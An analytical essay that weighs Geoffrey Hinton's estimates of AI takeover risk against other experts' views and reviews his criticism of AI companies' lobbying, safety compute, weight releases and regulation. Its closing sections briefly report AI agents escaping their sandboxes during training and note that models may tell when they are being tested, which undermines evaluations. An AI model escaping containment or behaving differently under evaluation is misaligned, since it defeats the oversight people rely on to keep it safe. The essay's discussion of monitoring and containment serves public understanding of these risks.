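Most AI researchers probably put the chance of disaster above 1%, but "pretty much all" is too strong. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, but a sizeable minority could still have been below 1%. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad, so Hinton's range is well within the mainstream of his field. The survey predates the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

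Skilled general forecasters have been much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records on ordinary political and economic questions gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The AI specialists gave 3%. The forecasters knew less about AI, and nobody has shown that skill at predicting elections carries over to events without precedent. Still, they are well qualified, and their median is below the lower limit that Hinton thought everyone could accept.

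Other dissenters are harder to compare with Hinton because they don't give numbers. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues each answered the title question for the news site The Conversation, and three of the five said no. Someone who says no might mean a chance of one in fifty or one in a million. LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction is closer to a number, but Thompson, summarising LeCun's position at the AI for Good summit, said only that LeCun considered the odds of misaligned AI "relatively low", since developers would have to design bad intentions into it.

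Other dissenters put the risk near the top of the range. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted the Newsnight interview, was closer to Hinton, estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

Most of these estimates are about extinction, while Hinton's claim on CBS was about takeover. A 1% chance of losing control is easier to believe than a 1% chance of everyone dying, so his description of expert opinion may have been more accurate than it appears from the comparison.

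### Jensen Huang's attack

In September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Huang on his New York Times podcast about Hinton's estimate, which *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He called the track record of AI doomers "horrible". He also thought their predictions did harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college because they expect AI to take their jobs.

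Hinton mostly agrees with the first complaint. He told CNN that August that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities, and at the AI for Good summit he called all such numbers "gut feelings". There is no record of how often a species has survived building something more intelligent than itself. But a lack of evidence is no reason to prefer a low number. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang, in a CBS interview a few days before the podcast came out, gave "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He is probably right, and Hinton had not predicted otherwise, but this doesn't address Hinton's estimate, which covers the coming decades. Huang also suspected AI leaders who warn of catastrophe of having ulterior motives, though he has a motive too, because his company sells the chips that much of the industry runs on.

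The best evidence for Huang's complaint about track records is Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists from 2016, which came with advice to stop training new ones. At the AI for Good summit, Hinton said he had been "wrong by about a factor of three", though he didn't mean the number exactly, and partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism. Tripling the five years would move the date to 2031. The mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates, especially when a forecast depends on hospitals or other institutions adopting a technology. It is less relevant to a takeover, which wouldn't need their approval.

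The same forecast supports Huang's point about harm. A country that had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 would now be short of radiologists. Students who skip college because of a wrong prediction about AI would be harmed in much the same way. But a frightening warning can still be correct, so this is a reason to be careful with predictions, not evidence that the risk is low.

Even 30 years without a takeover would do little to settle who is right. Someone might consider two views equally likely, one that there is a 15% chance of a takeover in the next 30 years and the other that there is no chance. Thirty years without a takeover had a probability of 85% under the first view and 100% under the second, so the odds between them would move from 1:1 to 0.85:1. The person's belief in the first view would fall only from 50% to 46%. A takeover would settle the argument, but as Hinton told the Guardian,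 "you don't get a second chance".

Hinton replied that he was only pointing to a serious risk, and according to 凤凰网's fuller account, he admitted that nobody knows how serious it is. But Constantin quotes him as saying that if people were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

This is a good reason to take precautions, but it makes the exact figure much less important. Hardly anyone would board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing either. A commuter who took it twice a day could expect a crash about every ten weeks. Hinton's case for caution therefore requires only the weaker claim he made first, that the chance is above 1%.

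The figure matters more when precautions require giving up a lot. People can avoid a risky bus by waiting for another, but giving up AI would also mean giving up the better medicine and teaching that Hinton expects from it. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of a takeover by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the rule removes two percentage points, and a government might accept years of delay in return. If the risk is 1%, the rule removes only 0.1 percentage points, and the same delay is harder to justify. Hinton's wild guess does little to show which risk is closer to the truth.

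## Hinton's criticism of AI companies' safety efforts

Hinton thinks the companies building AI do too little to reduce the risk of a takeover. He told CBS that they lobby against regulation, neglect safety research and, in some cases, give away models they should guard. He also criticised Google, his former employer, for reversing its position on military work, and he worried that investors would corrupt Anthropic, the company he trusted most.

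### Lobbying against regulation

Hinton said of the big companies, "There's hardly any regulation as it is, but they want less". In PPC Land's longer version of the quotation, he gave short-term profits as their motive.

The best evidence for Hinton's criticism at the time was the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters. Hinton supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

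In March 2025, six weeks before the CBS broadcast, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. This would have left very little binding regulation at the state or federal level, although OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules. The companies told CBS News that they supported regulation in general, but they had mostly opposed the regulations lawmakers proposed.

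Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on regulation have since diverged. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI didn't, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

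Hinton's charge fits most of the industry better than it fits Anthropic, though Anthropic has critics here too. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The history of SB 1047 gives some support to both views of the company. The amendments Anthropic wanted weakened the bill by limiting the state's power to sue before a disaster had happened, but they also led Anthropic to support the bill cautiously.

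Hinton is less convincing about the companies' motive. In an interview that Fortune first published in August 2025, he again said that short-term profits drive the owners, while curiosity drives the researchers (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). But Anthropic has yet to make a net profit and has committed about $1 trillion to infrastructure, as Kennedy points out. Losing money for years to get ahead of rivals doesn't fit a short-term profit motive. A better explanation comes from industry insiders, who told Mills (2026), in *With $7 trillion on the line*, that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company in a race has a reason to resist any rule that might slow it down more than its competitors, even if its managers share Hinton's fears.

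### A third of the compute

Hinton wanted companies to spend "a significant fraction like a third" of their compute on safety research. CBS News asked all the labs it had mentioned what share they spent, and none gave a number. They may have had commercial reasons for keeping it secret, but a company spending close to a third would have had a good reason to say so.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new "Superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who developed the 2012 network with Hinton, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests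 for compute and never delivered the 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, that fifth would be about 2% of OpenAI's total two years later.

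In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The third Hinton proposed is more than five times as much. The gap is probably wider, since he was talking about all of a company's compute, while Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research and development used half of the total, safety's share of total compute would be 3%. The estimate covers only one week, but that week would have to be very unusual for the typical share to be close to a third.

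These shares depend heavily on what counts as safety. Training a model on human ratings makes it less likely to help someone build a weapon, but also makes it a better product. Research into how a network reaches its answers can reveal deception or help engineers make the network more capable. A company could therefore double its reported safety share by relabelling work it already planned to do.

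In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring therefore accounts for 20 of every 120 units of compute, or a sixth, on the work it covers. If that counted as safety, OpenAI would be halfway to the third that Hinton wants, at least on that work. But Hinton asked for research, and monitoring today's agents won't necessarily teach anyone how to make a superintelligence safe.

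Outside checks could make relabelling harder. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access that its own risk teams have. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job on their chips, including its type, user and the model involved, so auditors can separate capabilities research from everything else. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. However, their scheme is meant to verify a slowdown, and a company could satisfy it without doing more safety research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and 51% goes to customers.

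Hinton did not say where the extra compute should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a lab can take compute from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers either figure by less than one percentage point. The results depend on how much safety a given amount of compute produces, which nobody has measured, so they support Hinton's call for more safety compute more than the specific amount he proposed.

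Hinton's figure of a third seems to be a round number for "much more than now". Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You. At that rate, a third would be about $13 billion a year, or thirty times what the company spent on all its compute in 2023. Safety researchers may not be able to use that much money well right away, but 6% is low for a problem that Anthropic itself describes as potentially catastrophic.

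### Google's reversal on military AI

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build weapons, other technology mainly intended to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

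In February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Hinton was right that Google had reversed its position, because it had replaced specific promises with a general one that leaves far more to its own judgement.

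Hinton has since moved towards Google's position on weapons. He had campaigned for years for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but in 2026 he told NBC News that the matter was "more complicated than I used to think" (Çıtak (2026)), because "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" (TechBriefly (2026)). This is close to Google's argument that democracies need the technology to defend themselves. It is now harder for him to criticise Google just for being willing to work on weapons, but he could still object that it also dropped its promise about surveillance, which helping Ukraine doesn't require.

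### Releasing the weights

Hinton told CBS that Meta should not be releasing the weights of its models and that OpenAI should not follow through on its plan to do so. He called weights the equivalent of fissile material. The basic physics of a nuclear bomb is well known, but most groups can't build one because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get. Similarly, few criminals or terrorists can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a very large model. Someone who has the weights, however, can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for perhaps a few million.

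Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that keeps the weights to itself can watch for misuse, ban users and fix a fault for everyone. After releasing them, it can do none of this, and it can't recall the copies. Weights are worse than uranium in this respect because anyone who has them can copy them for free.

The comparison is too harsh in other ways. Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, while most people use open models for ordinary work. Weights are also only part of what an attacker needs. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Hinton's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because a hacker may need little more than the model and some computers.

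Supporters of open release point out that it lets independent researchers study models directly, lets a hospital use AI without sending patient records to another company, and keeps a handful of firms from controlling the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage everyone else.

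Before OpenAI released its open models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The model stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. This is a sensible answer to Hinton because it tests for the danger he fears. However, the result has to hold for years, since attackers can later apply better methods to the same weights.

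Companies have mostly ignored Hinton's advice against releasing the weights of large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also release theirs, so an American ban would achieve little unless China joined it, because attackers could download a Chinese model instead.

### Anthropic and its investors

In April 2025 Hinton called Anthropic the company "most concerned with safety" and noted that many safety researchers had moved there from OpenAI. He feared its investors might push it to release models too early. By May 2026 he thought competition and money were making it lose its focus on safety, according to NBC News' *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton says Anthropic strayed from its safety-first mission*. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying the company was "caught in a bind" because it had to raise money to compete.

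Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of its main safety commitments, sets out the safeguards the company should have before it builds or releases more capable models. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic dropped its promises in February 2026 to pause unilaterally if it fell short. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, so the change is roughly what one would expect given Hinton's worry, although it doesn't show that investors demanded it.

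Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said the company had had an "obsession with safety" from the start. Two months earlier, Sam Altman had called a listing "ill-advised" for OpenAI (Randall, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, 2026).

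Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can delay or stop the release of a model on safety grounds, and that the founders keep a great deal of control. Critics doubt that the trust would use its power, and a former employee said it had no meaningful power. Even a strong trust would address only part of the problem, because shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to buy more shares, and a company whose compute bill grows about fourfold a year may well need to sell some.

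The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories can't all have had the same objection, since they included the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had ridiculed fears of ambitious robots, as well as people who share those fears and others who want AI as fast as possible. It is more telling that Anthropic has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, as *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes.

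Hinton was milder that week, telling Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least warned people about the dangers, though he was not convinced by its argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. He asked whether someone worried about safety should join the most careful company and hope it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". According to Kennedy, Hinton firmly favors slowing down. The case for joining depends on the company staying careful while it races, and since 2025 Hinton has become less confident that Anthropic can.

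### Slowdowns, testing and regulation

In April 2025, Hinton wanted the public to "put pressure on governments to do something serious", as Nolan quotes him. He did not expect companies to do serious safety research unless governments insisted on it. Some companies' actions in 2026 are evidence against that expectation. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI and SpaceX backed him.

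Hinton said such calls were better than nothing but not good enough (Ma). He has a point, because each company still decides for itself when to stop. When OpenAI paused its training, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. A company can also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. OpenAI did go first, which makes its pause harder to dismiss, but it paused only part of its training, and nobody outside the company could decide for how long.

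Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models and likes the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Drug companies must prove that a product is acceptably safe before selling it, whereas AI companies mostly release a model first and deal with the problems afterwards. An FDA for AI would put the burden of proof on AI companies (虎嗅网). Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and that "the whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things".

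Hinton's steering wheel metaphor is a little too reassuring. An FDA-style regulator also acts as a brake whenever a product fails its tests, and Hinton himself wants AI to slow down. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reported his support for a slowdown less than two weeks before he used the metaphor. The two positions are compatible if he means that regulation should delay dangerous models without ending AI development.

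Testing AI is also harder than testing a drug. Evaluators can check whether a model can hack a network or help create a virus, but they have no reliable test for what it would do if it had a real chance to take control, especially if it can tell it is being tested. Independent testing would catch some dangerous models, but it can't yet provide the proof of safety that the FDA comparison suggests.

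Hinton made his case on 16 September 2026 at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders convened for senators from both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. The senators had responded well to the FDA comparison, and he left slightly more hopeful, but he noted that senators who attend such a briefing already care more than most.

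Congress was moving more slowly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass anything before the November elections. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do it.

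Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the kind of incident that brought Hinton to the Senate. AI agents have escaped from their sandboxes during training, before the models were released, so a regulator that examines only finished products would miss these escapes.

On 13 October Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists addressed this problem more directly by signing an open letter. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to keep a record of containment failures (Constantin). The record might prove more useful than the standards. Companies now decide how much to disclose about an escape, and a full count would give governments firmer evidence than Hinton's guess.
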